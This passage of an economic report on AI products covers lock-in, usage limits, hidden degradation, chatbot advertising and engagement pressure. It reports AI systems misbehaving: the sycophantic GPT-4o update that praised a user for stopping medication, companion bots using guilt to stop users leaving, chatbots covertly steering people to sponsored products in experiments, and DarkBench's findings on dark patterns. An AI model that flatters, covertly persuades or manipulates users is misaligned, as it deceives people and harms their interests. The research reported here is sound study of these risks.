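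Attachment to a particular model is harder to transfer. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, whose warm manner many people liked. Some users said they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, but only for paying subscribers. It removed the model again in February 2026, saying that just 0.1% of users chose it each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and they couldn't get the same model anywhere else.

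Businesses face more practical obstacles to switching. A software company may have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems that test and release its products, and its security staff may have spent months approving the tool. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within a year or so, while these switching costs persist. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said Anthropic needed to be so deeply integrated into its clients that it would be "almost impossible to switch". Investors evidently think a good AI company should build lock-in.

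Many of Anthropic's customers can currently reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. The trade is open and customers get a lower price, but the contracts make leaving harder.

Agents could create stronger lock-in than chatbots. An agent that books travel and pays bills needs access to email, calendars and bank accounts. Users gradually correct its mistakes and teach it whom to trust. Switching to a rival means granting that access again and risking early mistakes again. OpenAI began offering Dots, its always-on agent, to paying users worldwide in December 2026.

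Google and Microsoft also have users who are already locked in to their other products. Gemini, Google's AI model, is built into Google Docs and Android phones, so people who use them don't have to seek it out. Both companies can fund AI with profits from their other businesses, so they need revenue from it less urgently than OpenAI does.

### How often do customers switch?

The evidence on switching is mixed. In a survey of American businesses published in mid-2025 by Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that invests in Anthropic, 11% had changed their AI provider in the past year. Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing. The survey may understate how readily businesses move their spending, because a company can shift most of it to a new provider without dropping the old one.

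Axios cites data from Ramp, a corporate card company, showing that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026. This would be surprising if businesses were badly locked in. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. These customers clearly don't mind changing models, though they stayed with Anthropic.

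Consumers seem to switch chatbots less. Andreessen Horowitz estimated in late 2025 that fewer than one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users even visited another major chatbot. The rest may be locked in or content, and the figure is consistent with either. A better test would be whether they switch when ChatGPT raises its price or gets noticeably worse.

### Usage limits and a hidden cheaper plan

AI companies have often sold flat-rate subscriptions for less than it costs to serve their heaviest users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected. Anthropic and Google introduced plans costing $100 to $250 a month that spring. A new expensive tier can hurt users if the company moves features or generous limits out of a cheaper tier, though adding the tier does no harm by itself.

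In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, on top of limits that reset every five hours. It said fewer than 5% of subscribers would reach them. Some people were running Claude Code day and night, and others were sharing or reselling accounts. One customer on a $200 plan had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of computing.

That figure was probably based on Anthropic's list prices, which are higher than its costs. Even if $20,000 of use cost only a tenth of that to provide, Anthropic would have spent $2,000 on someone who paid $200. Anthropic chose to impose the limits and gained from them, while heavy users got a worse deal. Lock-in was weak, since a programmer could switch to a rival's tool the same day. Serving costs were close to revenue that year, so the limits look like cost recovery. Honest customers who had planned their work around the old limits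 still had reason to be annoyed.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that more recent limits also frustrated many customers, and predicts stricter pricing now that Anthropic must satisfy public shareholders. These later limits are harder to judge because serving costs now take a much smaller share of revenue, but Anthropic has also been short of computing power, which would require some form of rationing.

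Microsoft's treatment of its Office subscribers is a better candidate for extraction. It added Copilot, its AI assistant, to its consumer plans and raised their prices. In Australia, the annual Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159. The Australian consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million subscribers to believe they had to pay the higher price or cancel. In fact, they could keep their old features at the old price by switching to a "Classic" plan, but Microsoft showed them this option only after they had begun to cancel.

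Microsoft apologised for not being clearer and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to the Classic plan. Copilot costs money to run, and some customers no doubt wanted it. But a company that only wanted to cover that cost could have shown everyone both plans. If the regulator is right, Microsoft hid the cheaper plan from people who depended on Word and Excel, and all four conditions of the test are met for those who didn't want Copilot. The lock-in came from decades-old office software, and adding Copilot gave Microsoft an occasion to raise the price.

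### Has the model secretly got worse?

Users often complain that a model has become lazier or less intelligent since its launch. They could be right but unable to prove it. A company can change the model, the hidden instructions it receives, or the amount of computing it spends on each answer. It can also use a *router*, software that sends each question to one of several models. A router can save money without hurting anyone if it sends only easy questions to the cheaper model, but users usually can't check whether it does.

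Complaints are also poor evidence on their own. Models give different answers to the same question, so every user eventually gets several bad ones in a row. People try harder tasks as they grow more confident, and after reading that a model has declined, they notice mistakes they would once have ignored.

When GPT-5 came out, many users said it was worse than its predecessor. Altman said the next day that the router had been broken for part of the launch, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The complaints were partly right, though a one-day fault couldn't explain why people kept missing GPT-4o.

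Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a longer failure. Three faults had overlapped in August and early September:

1. Some requests went to servers set up for much longer documents. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour the share reached 16%.
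2. A misconfigured server sometimes picked words that made no sense, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question.
3. A change to how the model chose its next word exposed a hidden bug in other software, so the model sometimes missed the likeliest word.

About 30% of people using Claude Code during the first fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

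Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. This is the company's own claim, but stray Thai characters look much more like a fault than a way to save money. The episode doesn't meet the test's second condition, because Anthropic didn't choose the decline. It also shows that users can be right about a decline for weeks while a company's own measurements look normal.

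Independent tests can mislead too. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared GPT-4's answers to the same questions in March and June. The model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", so neither was much good at the task. The paper also reported that far less of the June version's code would run, but this was largely because the model had started adding formatting marks around the code. Such changes in behaviour can break a customer's software, but the model's ability may not have fallen.

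A sound test would need to do the following:

- Fix the questions and the marking scheme in advance, and keep the questions private so that no company can train on them.
- Use the same product as ordinary customers, with the same settings, from many accounts and at different times of day.
- Mark the answers without knowing when the model gave them.
- Ask enough questions to tell a real decline from chance.

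Faults in an AI service are easier to detect with many test questions and many accounts. In early 2026 the website MarginLab began running 50 coding tasks a day through Claude Code. If a model normally solves 60% of such tasks, chance alone can move a day's score by about 14 points either way. A fault that hit 16% of requests and halved the success rate on those would lower the overall score by less than 5 points, which a single day's test would probably miss. With 1,000 tasks, chance would move the score by only about 3 points either way. Anthropic's misrouted requests were also "sticky", meaning that a user sent to the wrong server tended to return there, so a tester with one account might have seen severe problems or none.

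### The falling price of capability

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast, even if some products have got worse. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on a test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Benchmarks overstate the ability of some cheap models, but not by enough to account for falls of this size.

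Prices have kept falling since. Anthropic reported in its IPO filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). This is the company's own figure. Total bills can still rise because customers give agents longer jobs and often want the newest model, but a business that spends twice as much to get five times as much work done has a better deal than before.

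Most users get far more for their money than they did in 2023, so for them the first condition of the test isn't met. Uber's passengers also got good value in 2015, when investors were paying for part of each ride. But much of the saving in AI comes from better chips and more efficient models, so it wouldn't disappear if investors stopped covering the losses.

Cheaper models are less useful to a customer who depends on a particular one. A company that has tuned its software to one model's behavior may have to rebuild that software when the developer retires the model, even if the replacement is cheaper and scores higher on benchmarks. Open-weight models offer some protection, since a customer who has downloaded one can keep running it for as long as they like.

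## What happens when a chatbot carries advertising?

More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, and OpenAI has sold ads since February 2026 to earn money from them. Google and Microsoft also sell ads in their AI products, while Meta uses what people tell its chatbot to choose the ads they see in its other apps. These ads are labeled and separate from the answer text. Experiments suggest that a chatbot could influence people far more if it promoted products in its answers, and that most users wouldn't notice.

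### How ChatGPT's ads work

OpenAI announced plans for ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on 9 February. The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers to adults on the free plan or the Go plan, which cost $8 a month at the time, according to Fortune (2026). More expensive plans have no ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

In OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company set out its main rules:

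- Ads do not influence answers, and each one carries a label.
- Advertisers cannot see conversations. They receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.
- ChatGPT shows no ads to people who say they are under 18 or who OpenAI predicts are, and none near topics such as health or politics.

OpenAI chooses ads to suit the conversation, so someone asking about recipes may see one for grocery delivery. It may also use past chats, though users can switch this off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ads are chosen by a separate system, in which a language model reads the chat and picks out possible ads. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) reports that advertisers describe the conversations where they want their ads to appear in up to 280 characters, then compete in an auction that considers relevance as well as price.

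ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. In May OpenAI let advertisers buy ads without going through its sales staff and dropped its $50,000 minimum, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). By 21 October ads were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI's advertising revenue is still small. On 31 August, the company said in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about 2% of its total revenue, and less than $1 a year for each weekly user. Fortune reported in January that OpenAI expected "low billions" in ad revenue in 2026.

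OpenAI could show many more ads. The price of a thousand views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026). At $25, OpenAI would need 40 billion views a year to earn $1 billion, or less than one a week for each user. This estimate is rough because advertisers now pay for clicks or sales instead of views in most campaigns. Stan asks whether ads could bring in $100 billion by 2030, a hundred times the August rate.

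The main rules haven't changed since February, but OpenAI now sells more kinds of advertising. At the launch it promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". By August it was offering "custom audiences", which usually means lists of particular people, such as a shop's past customers. In October it announced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) names WeightWatchers as a successful advertiser. That doesn't necessarily break the rule about health, which restricts the conversations in which ads appear. WeightWatchers could advertise beside a recipe, for example.

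In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It didn't say how it measured trust. The ads had been running for only six weeks, whereas Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully to extra ads. People may also leave an ad on the screen because they have learned to ignore it.

### Altman, Hitzig and Anthropic

Sam Altman has changed his mind about selling ads in ChatGPT but still opposes letting advertisers influence its answers. Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in 2024 he called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as "a last resort". By June 2025 he was saying on OpenAI's podcast that he was "not totally against" them, but that changing answers to suit whoever paid the most would destroy users' trust. When OpenAI announced the ads, he again promised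 not to do this and added that many people want to use a lot of AI and "don't want to pay", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned the week the tests began. In a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.*, she accepted that AI is expensive and that ads are not wrong in themselves. But she wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts because they believed it had nothing to sell them, and she worried that ads based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules but thought later ones might not, because the company would have a growing financial reason to break them. She pointed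 out that Facebook had also made early promises about privacy and then weakened them.

OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access, which matters to people who can't afford $20 a month. At present, ads pay for little of it. If each answer costs 2 cents, $1 a year covers 50 answers. If ad revenue grows, OpenAI's argument will become more convincing, but so will Hitzig's objection, because OpenAI will have more to gain from weakening its rules. She suggested other ways to pay for free access, including charging businesses more to subsidise everyone else.

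Anthropic promised on 4 February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads can look for the cause, whereas one with ads has a reason to check for a chance to sell something. Anthropic also mocked AI advertising in a Super Bowl commercial. Altman called the commercial dishonest because OpenAI had ruled out the kind of ads it showed, and he said Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people.

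Refusing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer free users to support. Anthropic also left open the possibility of reversing the decision, saying it would explain its reasons if it did.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft

In October 2024, Google announced ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results. It chooses these ads using both the user's question and the answer it has generated (Ji, Xu and Feng, *Monetizing Intelligence*, 2026).

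Google's AI Mode now carries ads too. In October 2026 Google extended them to ten more countries and began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States, according to *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026). *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) reports up to four in a single response, though ordinary search results have carried that many since 2016. Google also updated its privacy policy that month to say it may use information from Gmail, Drive and Photos to personalise ads if users connect those services to its AI search. It doesn't do so by default, according to *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search…* (Slashdot, 2026).

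The Gemini app still has no ads. In January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for them, but by December it was recruiting an engineering director to develop them. The job listing describes using several messages in a chat to work out what a person might buy. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google later made the job title less explicit.

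Meta has used conversations with its AI to choose ads and posts on Facebook and Instagram since December 2025. Someone who asks the chatbot about hiking may later see an ad for boots. Meta says it leaves out subjects such as religion, health and politics. Because the ads appear in a different app, users may not connect them with what they told the chatbot.

Microsoft has included ads in Copilot since 2023, when it was called Bing Chat, according to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024). Perplexity, an AI search company, tried ads and then gave them up.

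### Four degrees of influence

A sponsor can influence a chatbot's users in ways that range from a banner to a bribed adviser.

| Degree of influence | Who does it, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A labelled ad beside the answer | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft |
| An ad chosen from the conversation | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta |
| A sponsored product inside the answer | Google, in labelled blocks; otherwise only researchers |
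| A model trained or instructed to favour sponsors | Only researchers, as far as is publicly known |

Google has started to make it less clear whether an ad is beside an answer or inside it. In August 2026, it put rows of sponsored products within AI Mode's results, as Schwartz (2026) showed in *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit*. The ads still have labels and look different from the surrounding text.

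OpenAI is testing another borderline case, Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks an ad can chat inside ChatGPT with an agent sponsored by a business. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that OpenAI labels this conversation and describes it as "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers". The agent is like a salesperson, who is expected to favour the shop's products. But people talk to it in the same app where they ask ChatGPT for advice, and some may forget which of the two they are talking to.

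*LLMAdBench* (2026) describes PILA, a program that rewrites a finished answer to include a sponsored product without changing the model that wrote it. A company could therefore keep advertisers from influencing its model and still show users biased answers.

### When the chatbot does the selling

The best experiment on sponsored advice so far is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 people who often read ebooks to choose one from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

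Afterwards they asked people whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The last column below gives the share of the books each person named that were actually sponsored, averaged across everyone, with people who noticed nothing counted as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
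| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Compared with the search page, persuasion by the chatbot changed the choices of nearly 40% of people, while listing sponsored books first made little difference. This gives some support to OpenAI's emphasis on keeping ads out of its answers.

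With labels, the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was too small to distinguish from chance, although the study can't rule out a modest benefit. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, it persuaded fewer people but was much harder to catch, with only 14.6% of the people who talked to it reporting any bias.

The researchers also offered people $1 instead of their book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups, so people didn't seem to value a book less because a chatbot had persuaded them to choose it. After learning which books were sponsored, roughly one in seven of those in the persuasion groups who had kept their book changed their minds.

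These results probably overstate how easily a chatbot could sell something expensive, because the book was free and few people would think hard about choosing one. The experiment also provides little evidence about harm, because a randomly sponsored book is on average as good as any other. A real sponsor may pay for promotion because its product is overpriced or hard to sell.

Other researchers have tested what models do when a sponsor's interests conflict with the user's. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study in which instructions gently encouraged 23 leading models to recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models did so. The new paper repeats the test 100 times on each of 12 models and examines ways users could protect themselves. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations to zero on two OpenAI models and by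 a factor of 47 on ten open-source models.

The paper advises users to ask for a table, which may work because it puts the cheaper flight's price next to the sponsored flight's. But users have to suspect a problem before they ask, and a table can't help if the company has removed the cheaper flight from the list it gives the model.

People seem to object to sponsored answers mainly when they know the answers are sponsored. Brian Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, with labelled ads in its answers, or with unlabelled ones. Participants had trouble spotting the unlabelled ads and rated those answers more highly, but found the ads manipulative after learning about them. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a very small survey in which two of 48 people found ads within answers acceptable and 31 found them unacceptable.

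Labelling an ad honestly can reduce trust. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues, cited by Ji and colleagues, the AI seemed less neutral to users when a product was labelled as an ad, even though they had asked for that product. A company that relied only on satisfaction scores could therefore conclude that hidden ads were better than labelled ones.

### Who sees the ads and who pays to avoid them

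Ads can also affect people who never see them. In Ji and colleagues' model, a company with no competitors designs all its plans together and chooses three things for each: the quality of the answers (q), the amount of advertising (α) and the price (T). Quality can mean a better model, longer reasoning or a larger allowance of messages. A user gets

benefit = θ × g(q, α) − T

where θ is how much that user cares about quality, from 0 to 1, and g is the quality left after ads have done their damage. An ad might bias the advice, for example, or make users reluctant to share details that the chatbot needs.

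The company can't see anyone's θ, so it has to let people choose a plan. As with streaming plans, improving the cheap plan forces the company to charge less for the expensive one. Economists allow for this with the *virtual value* of each user:

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of users who care less about quality than a user at θ, and f(θ) measures how common users at θ are. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value simplifies to v = 2θ − 1. A user with θ = 0.4 has a virtual value of −0.2. That user would pay something, but serving them would cost the company more in discounts to keener users than it would earn. Without ads, the company therefore offers nothing useful to the less interested half of its users.

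Ads can make it profitable to serve people who would pay less than the service costs to provide. Suppose someone would pay $2 a month for a service that costs $3 to provide. A company that relies on subscriptions won't serve that person. If ads bring in $4 and leave the service worth $1 to that person, the company can offer it free, and both gain. In the model, the people who care least about quality see the most ads, the middle group sees some, and those who care most pay for a plan without ads.

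The middle group does worse. Suppose a better model would cost $2 more per user each month, and people on the middle plan would pay $3 more for it if there were no ads. If ads spoil half the improvement, they will pay only $1.50 more. Better answers may also raise ad revenue, say by 30 cents per user, but the total is still only $1.80, so the company keeps the weaker model. It has no such reason to withhold the better model from the plan without ads, so the quality gap between the two plans widens.

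Premium users then lose as well. Suppose a heavy user values the premium plan at $40 a month and the middle plan at $20, and the middle plan costs $8. The middle plan would leave that user $12 better off than having no plan, so the company can charge at most $28 for premium. If ads and a weaker model reduce the middle plan's value to $14 and its price to $6, it leaves the user only $8 better off, and the company can charge $32 for premium without improving it.

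Ji and colleagues find that limiting ads sometimes serves users better than banning them or leaving them unlimited. A ban would remove the revenue that funds the cheapest plan, while a moderate limit makes the lower plans more useful, which holds down the premium price. They also find that cheaper computing can reduce the number of ads but raise ad revenue. If 100 users each see ten ads worth 1 cent, the company earns $10. If better answers double the value of each ad and only 60 users still see ten ads each, it earns $12.

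Ji and colleagues assume that ads do more damage when the service is better, and that better answers make ads more valuable. They treat the second assumption as plausible rather than proven. Users in the model differ only in how much they care about quality, though in reality some rich people don't mind ads and some poor people hate them. The assumption that the company has no competitors matters most. If a rival's plan would leave the heavy user $12 better off, the company can't charge more than $28 for premium, however bad its middle plan becomes. OpenAI has such rivals, so it would find it harder to raise prices by making its middle plan worse.

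OpenAI could test much of the model by randomly varying the number of ads and the quality of answers on its free and Go plans. It would need to measure how much ad revenue rises when answers improve, whether people who see more ads share less about themselves, and how many upgrade to Plus. Users can also give up messages in return for no ads. If OpenAI varied how many messages they had to give up, their choices would show how much they disliked the ads.

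Outsiders could compare countries, since OpenAI introduced ads at different times in different places between February and October 2026. If the model is right, after ads arrive Go should get worse relative to Plus, or Plus should become more expensive. The comparison would be less useful if OpenAI sets the same limits and prices worldwide, or if it introduced ads first in countries where it already planned to change limits or prices.

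## Does the pursuit of engagement change how AI models behave?

It can. In the best-documented case, which did not involve advertisers, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT in April 2025 that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI has said that users' ratings probably contributed to the problem, and that it went ahead with the release because of good results in user tests. It is harder to establish whether pressure to grow was behind those decisions, partly because *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, also has other causes.

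### How ratings shape a model

Users' approval can affect a model during training and when the company decides what to launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both steps. Late in training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using a set of *reward signals* and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they use the product.

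Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her plan to put $40,000 of savings into a bakery. The plan needs 300 customers a day, on a street where the last bakery had 120. One possible answer praises the plan as bold and well thought out, while another points out the missing customers. Everyone who gets the flattering kind of answer gives it a thumbs-up, but only 30% of people who get the critical kind do. Experts who check the facts give the flattering answer 0.4 out of 1 and the critical one 0.9. The total score depends on how much the company counts the users' ratings:

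| Weight given to users' ratings | Flattering answer | Critical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Training makes the model more critical at 20% and more flattering at 50%, although nobody asked for flattery. The bakery fails a year after the woman gave her thumbs-up.

Return visits can have a similar effect even if the company never trains on them. A company that tests several versions of a model, launches the one that brings people back most often, and repeats this with each update will gradually select for whatever makes people return. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year.

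### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. When one user said he was going to stop taking his medication, the reply included "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). OpenAI later said the model's replies had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

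The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and feedback, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked like an improvement when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the bakery example, this is like moving from the first row of the table to the second.

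OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

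Altman soon admitted that recent updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", as quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the deleted text included "Try to match the user's vibe". On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first, according to The Decoder (2025).

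OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users try new models early and to announce even small updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not say how it would measure that satisfaction.

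### Was the growth target to blame?

OpenAI's account doesn't mention growth targets, but *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a company under enormous pressure to justify its valuation. According to a summary by The Decoder, the share of users who came back each day and each week became a key measure of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. A version called "HH" won the A/B tests because people returned to it more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers released it anyway.

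OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but if the Times is right, the company had a specific warning and overruled it.

The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* adds that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, with ChatGPT collecting millions of these choices a day. Early versions trained this way were not much better at science or reasoning. Some staff warned that relying too much on these choices could make the model unsafe, but its popularity encouraged engineers to continue.

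By OpenAI's account, it trained the model on ratings, considered usage before launching it and overrode its testers' doubts. The claim that return visits decided the launch depends on the Times's reporting. It is reasonable to infer that managers accepted the risk because they needed growth, but the strongest evidence of a numerical target comes from six months later, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" and the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The managers may also have believed that people were returning because the model was more helpful, which is often why people return to a product.

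The episode shows how enshittification could happen in a chatbot, but it doesn't meet all four conditions of the test. OpenAI chose to launch a worse product, but withdrew it too quickly to gain much. Its users could also easily switch to other products, which gave the company a reason to act quickly.

The Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update can't explain all of this, because Altman was already receiving worrying emails in March, and the version that OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too. These cases also can't show how many of the people would have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

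### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app.

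Five of the six apps responded with emotional pressure, such as guilt or hinting that the user would miss something, an average of 37.4% of the time. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this, and including it lowers the average to about 31%. Flourish focuses on mental health, is run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, any of which could explain the difference.

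The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
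|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 70 |

The promise of "one more thing" increased messages more than fourteenfold but kept people chatting for only about 80 extra seconds. The tactic worked just as well after a five-minute chat. People stayed out of curiosity or to object, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. In about three-quarters of the 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user repeated that they wanted to leave.

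How much trust the app lost depended on how obvious the pressure was. Clingy and threatening replies made people much more inclined to quit, but the most effective reply had no detectable downside. A company that ran A/B tests would therefore probably settle on that reply, much as a shopping site might settle on mild dark patterns. The evidence for these downsides is only what people said about an app they had never used, so it doesn't show whether real customers would leave.

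The study also can't show that the companies planned any of this. De Freitas and colleagues say the replies could come from instructions or training, or be a side effect that designers haven't noticed. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and some users may want a possessive one.

General chatbots have milder ways of prolonging a conversation. In interviews for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, one person complained that "every chat ends with a series of questions". CDT (2026), a research report on chatbot dark patterns, lists prolonging conversations as one of them. But a closing question can also be useful, as when a chatbot asks the future baker how much rent she will pay.

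### DarkBench

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such behaviour by giving 14 models 660 prompts they wrote to bring out six kinds of dark pattern. Three of those models then judged all the answers. They found dark patterns in 48% of answers on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
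|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when rewording it | 79% |
| User retention | Encouraging a sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or harmful content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to suit the user's beliefs | 13% |

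The 48% average is a poor measure of engagement-seeking because it includes sneaking and harmful content, which have little to do with keeping users. The user retention score is also hard to interpret. In one prompt, a lonely user asks for encouragement and says "i could really use a friend right now". A warm reply could count as a dark pattern even though the user asked for it.

Using models as judges adds further errors. Gemini was more lenient than the other judges about brand bias in Google's own models. When judging sycophancy, it agreed with human reviewers on 89% of answers, but if only 13% of answers are sycophantic, a judge that never reports any will be right 87% of the time. All three judges were much more reliable on harmful content.

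Kran told VentureBeat that the pursuit of profit and engagement may lead developers to introduce or tolerate sycophancy. DarkBench measures what models write, so it can't show why companies built them that way.

### Newer models

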